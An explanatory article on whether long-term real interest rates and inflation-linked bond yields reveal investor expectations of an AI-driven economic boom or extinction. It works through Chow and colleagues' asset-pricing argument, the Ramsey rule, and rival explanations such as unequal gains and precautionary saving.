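# Long-range forecasts of an AI-driven economic boom: what investors' prices and experts' projections say

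## Long-range growth forecasts and 30- to 50-year bonds

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters explicitly estimate how much an economy will produce several decades from now. Investors do so implicitly, because the price they will pay today for a bond that matures in the 2050s depends partly on how rich they expect to be by then. In January 2023 the two kinds of forecast seemed to clash. Some AI forecasters gave better than even odds of an AI-driven transformation within thirty years, while governments in rich countries had recently been borrowing for thirty or fifty years at real interest rates (rates after inflation) close to zero.

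The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out the clash that month in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and developed the point in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The essay used AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the economy or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's smoothed estimates put the odds of its arrival at 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The cumulative probability is about 45% by 2043 and a little over 60% by 2052.

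By contrast, real yields on long-term bonds were low. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% a year, which returns roughly 30 pence of purchasing power at maturity for every pound invested. The US 30-year real yield averaged 0.7% over 2022. "Close to zero" was already a loose description of the US yield by the time the essay appeared, since the monthly average in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* had risen from −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.42% in January 2023.

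Yields have since risen much further. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since sales of that bond resumed in 2010, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

### Compounding, and three sizes of boom

Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in an economy's output of goods and services, adjusted for inflation. Each year's growth builds on the last, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in output over time.

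| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 30 years | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 4% | 18 years | 3.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 2,600 times | about 500,000 times |

People use "boom" for almost anything below the top row. The most modest version is a small rise in productivity growth. If AI added half a percentage point a year to an economy growing at 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. In any single year, though, the extra growth would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation.

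Forecasting a return to post-war growth is a bigger claim, because output per person would have to rise faster than it did then. US output grew by about 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but a good part of that came from a fast-growing population, and the population now grows much more slowly.

Explosive growth would be much faster. Chow and colleagues define it as growth of at least 30% a year, a threshold they take from a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson. The world economy has never come near that rate. Two people who both forecast "an AI boom" by mid-century may therefore disagree about the size of the economy by a factor of a thousand, so any comparison with the bond market depends heavily on whose forecast is used.

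### What an inflation-linked bond pays

An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums of money. Its nominal yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end, and part of that return only makes up for inflation. The real yield is what remains. Nobody knows an ordinary bond's real yield in advance because nobody knows future inflation, so economists who study real rates through ordinary bonds have to estimate what inflation people expected at the time. Chow and colleagues consider those estimates so poor that they prefer to read real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds.

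The US version of such a bond is the Treasury Inflation-Protected Security, or TIPS, and the British one is the index-linked gilt. The US Treasury raises the principal of a TIPS, the sum it owes at the end, in line with consumer prices. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that the US consumer price index rose from 325.252 in January 2026 to 337.511 in October, an increase that would raise a principal of $1,000 to about $1,038. The bond also pays interest twice a year at a rate fixed at auction, applied to the adjusted principal, so the payments keep pace with prices too. On 3 December 2026 the 10-year TIPS yielded 2.95% and the ordinary 10-year Treasury bond 5.08%. The gap of 2.13 percentage points is roughly the average inflation that investors expected over the decade.

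TIPS yields measure the real interest rate only roughly, because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds and investors may pay extra for protection against inflation surprises. Chow and colleagues acknowledge problems of this kind but use the raw yields anyway. The errors could easily hide a forecast of 2.5% growth, but they would have to be very large to hide a forecast of 30%.

A bond's price and its yield move in opposite directions. At a real yield of 1.6%, a government bond that makes one payment in thirty years, worth $100 in today's purchasing power, sells for about $62. If investors then demand a real yield of 4.6%, the price falls to about $26, because the payment is fixed and a new buyer can earn the higher yield only by paying less for the bond. The existing owner has lost 58% of the bond's market value, although the government will still make the payment in full.

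Traders measure this sensitivity by a bond's duration, which is approximately the percentage fall in its price for each one-point rise in its yield. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a fund of long-dated TIPS with a duration of 20 years would lose about 20% of its value if yields rose by one point. The approximation overstates the loss for larger rises. Anyone who expects a large rise in long-term yields therefore has a strong reason to sell long bonds early, and that selling is how beliefs about the 2040s can affect prices today.

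The horizon stops at 30 to 50 years because governments do not sell inflation-linked bonds that run much longer. The US Treasury sells TIPS with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years, and the real yields it publishes stop at 30 years (U.S. Treasury, *Daily Treasury Rates*, 2026). Britain has sold inflation-linked bonds with terms of about 50 years. Austria has a 100-year bond, but its payments are nominal, so its yield reflects expected inflation over the century as well as the growth outlook. If investors expected a boom to start in the 2080s, the yields on inflation-linked bonds would not directly reflect it.

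The American record is also short. The Treasury first offered 30-year TIPS in April 1998, stopped in October 2001 and resumed in February 2010 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). The first of these bonds will not mature until 2028, so nobody can yet compare a 30-year TIPS yield with growth over the full 30 years that followed.

### Isolating the later decades

A 30-year yield is a time-weighted average of rates over all thirty years, including the next few, about which AI forecasters and everyone else may largely agree. If investors can earn a real return of 2% a year for the first ten years and 5% a year for the next twenty, $100 grows to $122 after ten years and $323 after thirty. The 30-year yield is the steady annual rate that gives the same final amount, which is 4.0%. It therefore understates how high rates are in the last twenty years.

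The calculation also runs backwards. If the 10-year yield is 2% and the 30-year yield is 4%, then the rate for years 10 to 30 has to satisfy

(1.04)³⁰ = (1.02)¹⁰ × (1 + f)²⁰

which gives f of about 5%. This f is a forward rate: the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a future period. An investor can actually lock it in, by borrowing for ten years and lending the money for thirty. Analysts have a shorthand for such rates. The label "5y5y" in a chart in Morningstar's *Don't panic about bond market selloff* (2026) means the five-year rate that starts five years from now.

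Forward rates sharpen the 2023 puzzle slightly. By Chow and colleagues' figures, US 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6% at the end of 2022, which implies a forward rate of about 1.6% for years 10 to 30. So US bond prices gave no sign that investors expected higher real rates in the 2030s and 2040s, when most of Cotra's probability fell, than in the 2020s.

A forward rate reflects both expected future short-term rates and a term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Government deficits or uncertain inflation can raise the term premium even if investors' growth expectations don't change.

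### The Ramsey rule

To get from an interest rate to a growth forecast one needs a theory that connects them. The usual one is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth in consumption per person over the same period. ρ (rho) is impatience, including the risk of not being alive to enjoy the money later. σ (sigma) measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption rather than be poor in one period and rich in another. The real interest rate equals impatience plus the product of growth and the wish to smooth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so real interest rates have to be higher to persuade them.

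With the values Chow and colleagues use, ρ of 1% and σ of 1, the model's real rate is one percentage point above growth. Growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, 2.5% implies 3.5%, 4% implies 5%, and 30%, if everyone were certain of it, implies 31%. These rates are too high for the recent past. The US yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, which in this model implies growth per person of only 0.6%, and few people expected growth that low. Chow and colleagues call this a known fault of such a simple model and rely on the differences between its predictions rather than their levels.

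The half-point difference in yield between expecting a small productivity lift and expecting none is well within the market's ordinary movement. In FRED's monthly averages, the 30-year real yield rose from 1.97% in August 2023 to 2.48% in October, then fell to 1.95% by December. Investors' views of the next thirty years cannot have changed that much and changed back in four months. An expected return to post-war growth might be visible if nothing else were moving yields at the time. Confident expectation of explosive growth would be hard to miss, because real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues assembled, which go back to 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States.

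### Median, mean and price

However, hardly anyone is certain of explosive growth, and most people who take it seriously only give it some probability. A range of possible outcomes can be reduced to a single number in several ways. The median is the value that the outcome is as likely to be above as below. The mean is the average of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bond price combines the possibilities differently from both.

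Suppose an investor sees only two possible futures. In one, consumption per person grows by 2% a year for thirty years. In the other, it grows by 30% a year, beginning at once. The table applies the version of the Ramsey rule that allows for uncertainty, with the same ρ and σ as before, to different beliefs about how likely each future is.

| Chance of explosive growth | Median growth forecast | Mean growth forecast | 30-year real yield |
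|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 2% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 30% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 31% |

The yield moves little until the boom is close to certain, because a bond's fixed payment matters most in the futures where investors are poorest. Someone whose consumption has grown 2,600-fold will barely notice another $100. An investor who sees a 10% chance of that future therefore values the payment only in the other 90% of cases, and offers about 10% less for the bond. Over thirty years, that discount adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the annual yield. Economists call this weighting each future by the marginal utility of money, which is the value of one more dollar to the person who receives it. Chow and colleagues use the same weighting in their model, so the gap they found does not come from mistaking a price for a simple average.

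The median growth forecast stays at 2% until the investor's probability of a boom passes one half, then jumps to 30%. As that probability goes from 49% to 51%, the bond yield rises by only a little more than a tenth of a point. A survey median of 2% is therefore compatible with a yield of 3% or 5%, and investors could all name 2% as their median forecast when the yield is 4.3%.

The median of a survey weights all respondents equally, whereas a bond price is, in Chow and colleagues' rough description, an average across investors weighted by their wealth. The beliefs of a pension fund with billions to lend therefore affect the price far more than those of an AI researcher with modest savings.

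## Why an expected boom should raise long-term interest rates

Someone who expects to be far richer in 2050 than today has little reason to save. Nor has someone who expects to be dead.

Chow and colleagues built their 2023 argument on this. People who take transformative AI seriously tend to predict that it will bring either enormous growth or human extinction. The essay calls AI "aligned" if it brings the growth and "unaligned" if it brings the extinction. People who expected either outcome would want to save less and borrow more today. Every borrower needs a lender, so the real interest rate would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend.

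Real rates on 30-year bonds were low in 2022. The essay concludes that investors either thought transformative AI unlikely before the 2050s or were badly mispricing bonds. The model linking beliefs to interest rates could also be wrong. Prices alone cannot rule that out, because comparing a market price with the price a theory predicts tests the theory and the investors at the same time. The economist Eugene Fama described this problem in 1970.

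Interest rates should rise whether investors expect a boom or extinction, which gives them one advantage over share prices as a measure of expectations. Extinction would make shares worthless and a boom might make them more valuable, so share prices could stay flat even if investors were sure that one or the other was coming.

The core claim has stayed the same through several revisions. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) cite a June 2026 version, now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They describe the same two routes to higher rates, but also note that AI could push rates down by making people less sure of their future consumption, which may lead them to save more as a precaution.

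### From a saver's choice to the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, comes from a saver's choice between spending a dollar this year and lending it to spend the proceeds next year. The value of an extra dollar depends on how much the saver already consumes. The standard formula for that value is C^(−σ), where C is yearly consumption. Doubling consumption therefore halves the value of an extra dollar if σ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 2.

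Lending a dollar costs the saver C₀^(−σ) of satisfaction this year. Next year the saver gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth C₁^(−σ), and impatience shrinks the value of the repayment by a factor of 1 + ρ. If the repayment is worth more than the sacrifice, the saver should lend more. Each extra dollar lent makes this year leaner and next year richer, which narrows the difference, so the saver stops when

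C₀^(−σ) = (1 + r) × C₁^(−σ) / (1 + ρ)

Economists call this condition the Euler equation. If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀, and the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^σ

For small rates this is very close to r = ρ + σg.

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1, and the saver expects consumption to grow from $50,000 this year to $51,000 next year. A dollar next year is worth about 2% less than a dollar now because the saver will be richer, and another 1% less because of impatience. The saver will therefore lend only at an interest rate of about 3% or more. If the saver instead expects to consume $65,000 next year, that minimum rises to about 31%.

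This describes one saver who takes the interest rate as given. A whole economy can't consume next year's output this year, so Chow and colleagues simplify by treating the path of consumption as fixed. Only the interest rate can then adjust, and they ask what rate would leave people content with that path.

The derivation also assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less. Nicholas Decker disputes this in a piece excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He argues that if AI makes goods much better, not just more plentiful, money might be worth more in the future and people might save more.

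### The risk of death

Extinction risk raises rates through ρ. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 is attractive because the borrower expects to repay only $5 on average. It stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when a $10 loan costs $20 to repay. For small risks, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the real rate, whatever the value of σ.

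Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to extinction risk, but Chow and colleagues review several studies by economists of how people respond to their own risk of dying. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. Other Malawians invested more in farming and livestock after learning from researchers that they had been too pessimistic about how long they would live. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

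The evidence on shared risks is much weaker. The 2023 essay reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. According to the later paper by the same authors, American surveys link that fear to *more* saving, while a comparison of 19 OECD countries links it to less. Nuclear war is also a poor stand-in for extinction, because it would probably leave survivors who could use their savings.

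### Borrowing by firms

Besides leading households to save less, an expected boom should make firms want to borrow more. Basil Halperin, one of the three authors, made this point in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably raising interest rates already.

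Some central bankers apply the same reasoning to the neutral rate, or r∗, the short-term real rate at which the economy is neither overheating nor slack. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Barr, who expects AI to raise firms' demand for capital and lead households to save less in anticipation of higher wages. Barr had modestly raised an estimate of r∗ the year before because of higher productivity.

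Miran, a Fed governor in 2025, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, take the opposite view. They argue that AI lowers production costs and expands the economy's capacity so much that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Which view applies seems to depend largely on whether spending or capacity grows first. If people see a boom coming, they can spend more before the extra output exists, and Barr's reasoning applies. Miran and Warsh's argument fits better if the boom surprises people.

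Central banks can also move real rates for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. When a central bank raises its rate to fight inflation, growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates can coincide with low growth. That effect should fade as prices and wages adjust, which is why Chow and colleagues look at long-term rates.

### From AI forecasts to a 30-year yield

To turn forecasts of AI into a bond yield, Chow and colleagues use a version of the Euler equation that allows for many possible futures. For a bond that pays one dollar after T years, adjusted for inflation,

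price = average over all futures of (C_T / C₀)^(−σ) / (1 + ρ)^T

where a future in which humanity is extinct counts as zero. The yield follows from the price.

In their model, consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Following Cotra's estimates, the yearly chance of arrival is 2% for the first seven years, 3% for the next seven and 4% for the sixteen after that. When the AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and humanity dies out, which they take from the median estimate of the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there. As before, ρ is 0.01 and σ is 1.

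The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% at every maturity if there is no chance of transformative AI. Using Cotra's odds raises the 30-year rate to 5.9%.

The predicted 30-year rate depends little on whether AI is expected to bring a boom or extinction. It is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it is certain to be unaligned. The timing of AI has a much larger effect. Scaling Cotra's odds down to a 20% chance of arrival by 2043 reduces the increase in the rate to 1.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance reduces it to 0.5. A 50% chance of arrival within five years, with the same yearly chance after that, would add 13 points.

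### A shortcut

A simple approximation, not taken from Chow and colleagues, gives nearly the same numbers. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a bond's payment may be worth nothing to investors if they are extinct or if they can already consume whatever they like. Thirty years of explosive growth comes close to the second case.

So suppose that futures with explosive growth or extinction add nothing at all to the bond's value. If P is the chance that one or the other begins by year T, the bond is worth only 1 − P of its ordinary price, and its yield rises by about

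−ln(1 − P) / T

Under Cotra's odds, the chance of getting through all thirty years without transformative AI is 0.98⁷ × 0.97⁷ × 0.96¹⁶, or 36.5%. P is therefore 63.5%, and the yield rises by about 3.4 percentage points. The full model gives 3.1. The approximation also works for the other forecasts:

| Forecast of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise by the shortcut | Rise in the full model |
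|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's odds | 63.5% | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 87.5% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 98% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |

The shortcut gives a slightly high estimate because some booms start late. If 30% growth begins only two years before the bond matures, investors are not yet very rich, and the payment keeps about 60% of its ordinary value. Extinction eliminates all of that value even if it comes in the final year, so the model's rate is highest when AI is certain to be unaligned.

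The effect on yields also depends on when a boom or extinction might come. Under the formula, a 20% chance spread over thirty years adds about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield, but the same chance within ten years adds 2.2 points to the ten-year yield. If AI alone caused a one-point rise in the 30-year real yield, then by the same formula investors would have to see at least a 26% chance of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years.

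### Why a modest boom looks different

The shortcut fails for anything much smaller than explosive growth, because people in those futures still want the money. Suppose that AI raises growth from 1.8% to 3.8% a year for thirty years. People would then consume 79% more than they otherwise would have, but with σ of 1 the bond's payment would keep 56% of its ordinary value. An investor who was certain of this boom would want about two points more yield, which is σ times the extra growth. The shortcut, with P equal to 100%, gives an infinite rise. If the boom has a 50% chance, the correct rise is 0.8 points, while the shortcut gives 2.3.

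Bonds are therefore of limited use for detecting ordinary optimism. In the March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, Halperin said that even growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding by recent American standards, would be hard to read from interest rates. Halperin uses rates only to rule out a confident expectation of annual growth of 10% or 30% in the near future.

### How much depends on σ

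Economists disagree widely about σ. Chow and colleagues treat values from 0.5 to 5 as usual. (Their paper uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so the range appears there as 0.2 to 2.) They cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a value of 10, but their own regressions of real rates on expected growth give about 0.5 on average.

This disagreement makes the effect of a modest boom very hard to predict, because the predicted rise in yields is proportional to σ. A one-point increase in growth could add anywhere from half a point to five points to yields. The disagreement matters much less for transformative AI. In the next table, the row for σ = 1 gives the published result, and the other rows are approximate recalculations of the same model with only σ changed.

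| σ | 30-year rate without AI | With Cotra's odds | Rise | Rise from one extra point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.1 points | 0.33 points |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.9% | 3.1 points | 1 point |
| 2 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 3.4 points | 2 points |

The effect of a modest boom is six times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, but the effect of Cotra's odds is only about 1.6 times as large. The second effect varies less because someone a thousand times richer would gain little from a bond's payment under any of these values.

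The model predicts an ordinary rate of 2.8% without AI, above the 1.6% observed at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between the rates with and without AI, which mostly avoids the problem. Lowering ρ enough to match the observed rate would barely change that difference. Lowering σ to a third would also match the observed rate, but it would reduce the difference from 3.1 points to 2.1. However, a third is below the usual range for σ, and two points would still be a large rise.

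The discrepancy has since disappeared without any change to the model. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, almost exactly what the model predicts with no chance of transformative AI. Someone who trusts the model's predicted level of rates would conclude that investors expect no AI boom, but one who trusts only its predicted changes could point out that the yield had risen since the end of 2022 by about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 should add. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

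### Precaution and stagnation

People also save because they are unsure how rich they will be. If yearly consumption growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if consumption is lognormal), the Ramsey rule gains a term:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

Here v is the variance of growth. More uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because an extra dollar gains more value in bad years than it loses in good ones.

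For the economy as a whole, this term is tiny. If growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, v is 0.0004, and with σ of 1 the rate falls by only 0.02 points. Growth would have to stray by about 15 points in a typical year to lower the rate from 2.8% to 1.6%. Individual incomes are far more volatile than national ones, so personal risk is a more likely explanation for the lower rate. Chow and colleagues cite a model by the economist Iván Werning in which the risk of losing income lowers the real rate by a fixed amount and leaves the effect of growth unchanged. In that case, 2.8% and 5.9% would both be too high by the same amount, and the gap between them would not change.

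But the gap shrinks if people who expect AI also become more afraid of being poor. In the 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues test how much bad futures matter by adding a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053, which they consider higher than realistic. The rise in rates under Cotra's odds then falls by about a third, from 3.1 points to 2.1, even though those odds give transformative AI a much larger chance than 20%.

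Stagnation is a mild case, because nobody gets poorer. Suppose instead that investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth, an 80% chance of ordinary growth, and a 10% chance of ending up half as rich as they would have been without AI. With σ of 1, the bond's payment is worth roughly nothing in the boom and twice its ordinary value in the bad future. Its average value is

0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1

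which is exactly what it would be if AI did not exist. These investors give a 10% chance to the largest boom in history, and the 30-year yield does not move. With σ of 2, the payment is worth four times its ordinary value in the bad future, and the yield *falls* by 0.6 points.

The prospect of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers real interest rates, whereas the prospect of extinction raises them. A boom that enriches some people and impoverishes others can also lower rates, if the losers are the ones who buy bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper that models a boom with unequal gains, in which growth rises to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

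## Why investors could expect a boom while rates stay low

Yields that look too low for an AI boom could have three explanations: investors may have considered the case for a boom and rejected it, they may never have given it much thought, or they may expect a boom that bond prices fail to show. Low yields accurately reflect investors' expectations in the first two cases but are misleading in the third. Economists have proposed several reasons the third could happen. Investors who expect a boom might want to own long bonds anyway, or they might see no profitable way to bet against them.

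### Unequal gains

The paper mentioned above is by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

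The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one saver who receives the average income. Maresca instead uses a heterogeneous-agent model, in which households differ, so average income can rise sharply while some households do badly.

A simple example, not from Maresca, shows how this can lower the safe rate. With ρ of 1% and σ of 1, a worker who expects to consume 2% more next year will lend at 3% or above. If there is also a 3% chance that AI takes the worker's job and halves their consumption, they will lend at about 0%, because a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after that loss as it is today. An owner of AI companies who expects to consume 20% more next year will lend only at 21% or above. If only workers buy bonds, the safe rate can be about zero even while the economy grows very fast.

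Shares look less attractive to their owner because they pay best in futures where the owner is already rich, so the owner wants a high average return for holding them. This is a standard way economic models produce a large equity premium.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* (2026) makes a similar argument about safe assets. PIMCO, a large bond investor, expects households at risk of losing work to save more and to put the money somewhere safe. It contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology raised incomes widely. (PIMCO also suggests that faster growth would lower yields by improving government finances.)

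But a worker who fears AI could buy AI shares instead of bonds, since those shares should do well if AI takes the worker's job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who do this. They cannot buy privately held AI capital, so they bid up publicly traded AI shares. (Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything in the paper except the preface.) If many savers protect themselves this way, the fear of displacement will mostly affect share prices, and bond yields will fall less.

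Chow and colleagues answered the inequality objection in their 2023 essay. Wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so even if only a small elite becomes extremely rich, its wish to spend early should largely determine the interest rate. Chow and colleagues also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. This second reply is weaker against Maresca, because the boom Maresca considers is much smaller.

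Their point about wealth depends on whether the future rich can borrow. In the example, the owner should sell any bonds they have and then borrow from the worker at any rate below 21%, which would push the rate up. The rate stays near zero only if owners can't borrow enough or are too unsure of their gains to risk debt. AI companies can borrow on a large scale. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Unequal gains could still keep rates low ahead of a boom, but only if the people who expect to benefit have already sold their bonds and can't borrow much more.

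### A race to own capital

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that unequal gains can also push rates up. In its model, all households share the same beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, based on forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. The income from that work then goes to households according to how much capital they own.

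A household's share of the AI labour is proportional to k^λ, where k is its capital on the day AI arrives and λ (lambda) measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share, and the model matches Chow and colleagues' model without the risk of extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% when λ is 1, compared with about 3% when λ is 0.

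A rush to save would raise interest rates because capital earns a household a share of AI labour and bonds do not. Suppose capital pays 4% a year, and each dollar of it also carries a 5% chance of bringing in AI labour worth $2. That chance is worth about 10 cents, so a bond has to pay roughly 14% to match it. As households accumulate capital, its ordinary return falls, but bond rates stay high.

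The opposite results seem to come from the assumption about whether households differ. Households in the 2025 model are alike, so they all save the same extra amount and none gains on the others, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma. They also all share in the 30% growth, so none needs a safe bond as insurance against being left out. If households differ, some can lose, and a bond that keeps its value becomes worth having.

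Real-world savers who feared AI could trust only capital to protect them, or they could trust bonds. If they trusted only capital, short-term real rates would rise to 10% or more, and nothing like that has happened. If they trusted bonds, the effect would be much harder to detect.

### Savers who get richer

The people who gain most from AI might also be the people who save most. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that capital owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate in this model is

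R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) is the strength of their wish to be wealthy. With ρ of 4%, for example, the rate is 3% when θW is one third. If the owners' wealth then triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%. AI sets this off by doing tasks that workers used to do, which moves income from workers to the owners of the machines. Workers' wages still end up higher than before, although their share of total income is smaller.

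However, the rate rises during the boom, when investment grows so fast that owners have to cut their consumption to pay for it. The lower rate comes only after they have built up enough capital. In Caballero's model, the boom also begins with investors overestimating the return on AI capital. If they discover the mistake too early, the economy slips back to where it started instead of reaching the lower rate.

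So this explains low rates after a boom better than low rates before one. If investors foresaw the whole sequence, forward rates would be higher for the years of heavy investment than for the decades after them. The model also concerns saving in general, and rich savers might well prefer shares to government bonds. Safe yields would then fall by less.

### Booms that may never come

Investors may also expect fast growth on average but be very unsure of getting it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy in which AI booms arrive at random, with a 4% chance each year after 2030. It puts expected long-run growth at about 7% a year. In a version where AI already dominates the economy, each boom nearly doubles consumption, so booms raise average consumption growth by almost four percentage points a year.

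If σ is 1, the simple Ramsey rule would raise the interest rate by about the same amount. But σ in that rule measures both the wish to smooth consumption over time and risk aversion, the dislike of risk. Wachter and Wachter separate the two, keeping the wish to smooth at 1 and varying only risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI | Rise in safe rate | Rise in equity premium |
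|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points | 1.72 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points | 3.14 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points | 3.59 points |

Even in the top row, the safe rate rises by only half as much as average growth, because investors value a bond's payment most if no boom comes. More cautious investors care even more about having money in that case, so they accept a low return on safe bonds and demand a high one on shares.

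This may be the most plausible explanation for low rates despite an expected boom, since it doesn't depend on unequal gains or on any obstacle to trading. But it works only while a boom in any given year remains unlikely. By the same formula, a 50% yearly chance of such a boom would raise the one-year safe rate by almost 11 percentage points, even with risk aversion of 3. Yields could therefore stay low if investors expected average growth of 6% or 7%, but not if they confidently expected explosive growth within the next few years.

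### Better things to buy

Decker objects that AI might make money more useful by creating better things to spend it on. This objection would apply even if everyone gained equally and nobody was uncertain. In a 2025 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin says it is one of the two or three best arguments against the interest-rate thesis. He gives an example that he credits to the economist Philip Trammell, in which a rider in Genghis Khan's horde could do little with an extra dollar except perhaps buy another horse, whereas someone today has far more to spend it on.

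Halperin replies that new goods have appeared throughout modern history, and fast growth has still tended to come with high interest rates. He adds that if incomes grew by 30% a year, people could probably afford even life-extending medicine without having saved for it. A commenter on *AGI Cannot Be Predicted from Real Interest Rates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the objection weakens the link between rates and beliefs about AI, but that most investors who expected a boom would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them afterwards.

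The reply is less convincing for anything that stays scarce. If only the richest tenth could get a treatment, people might save to be in that tenth.

### Betting against bonds

Critics of the 2023 essay have also asked why anyone who expects a boom would bother to correct bond prices.

Suppose an investor is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2040 and that nobody else will see it coming. The investor could short long-term bonds by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if yields have risen. But yields would rise only in 2040, when the investor will be either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. Nobody would pay much for the position in 2039, because the buyer would face the same problem a year later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

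It would make sense for an investor who expects a boom to spend more now. But even a billionaire's extra spending is tiny compared with the world's savings, so interest rates would rise only when millions of people started to save less.

Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be many years before AI arrives. A three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the value of a long-dated TIPS fund by nearly half. Chow and colleagues estimate that around $1 trillion is at stake in US Treasury bonds alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, with an average duration of four years, so the same rise would cut their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years left to maturity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written about betting against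 30-year government bonds.

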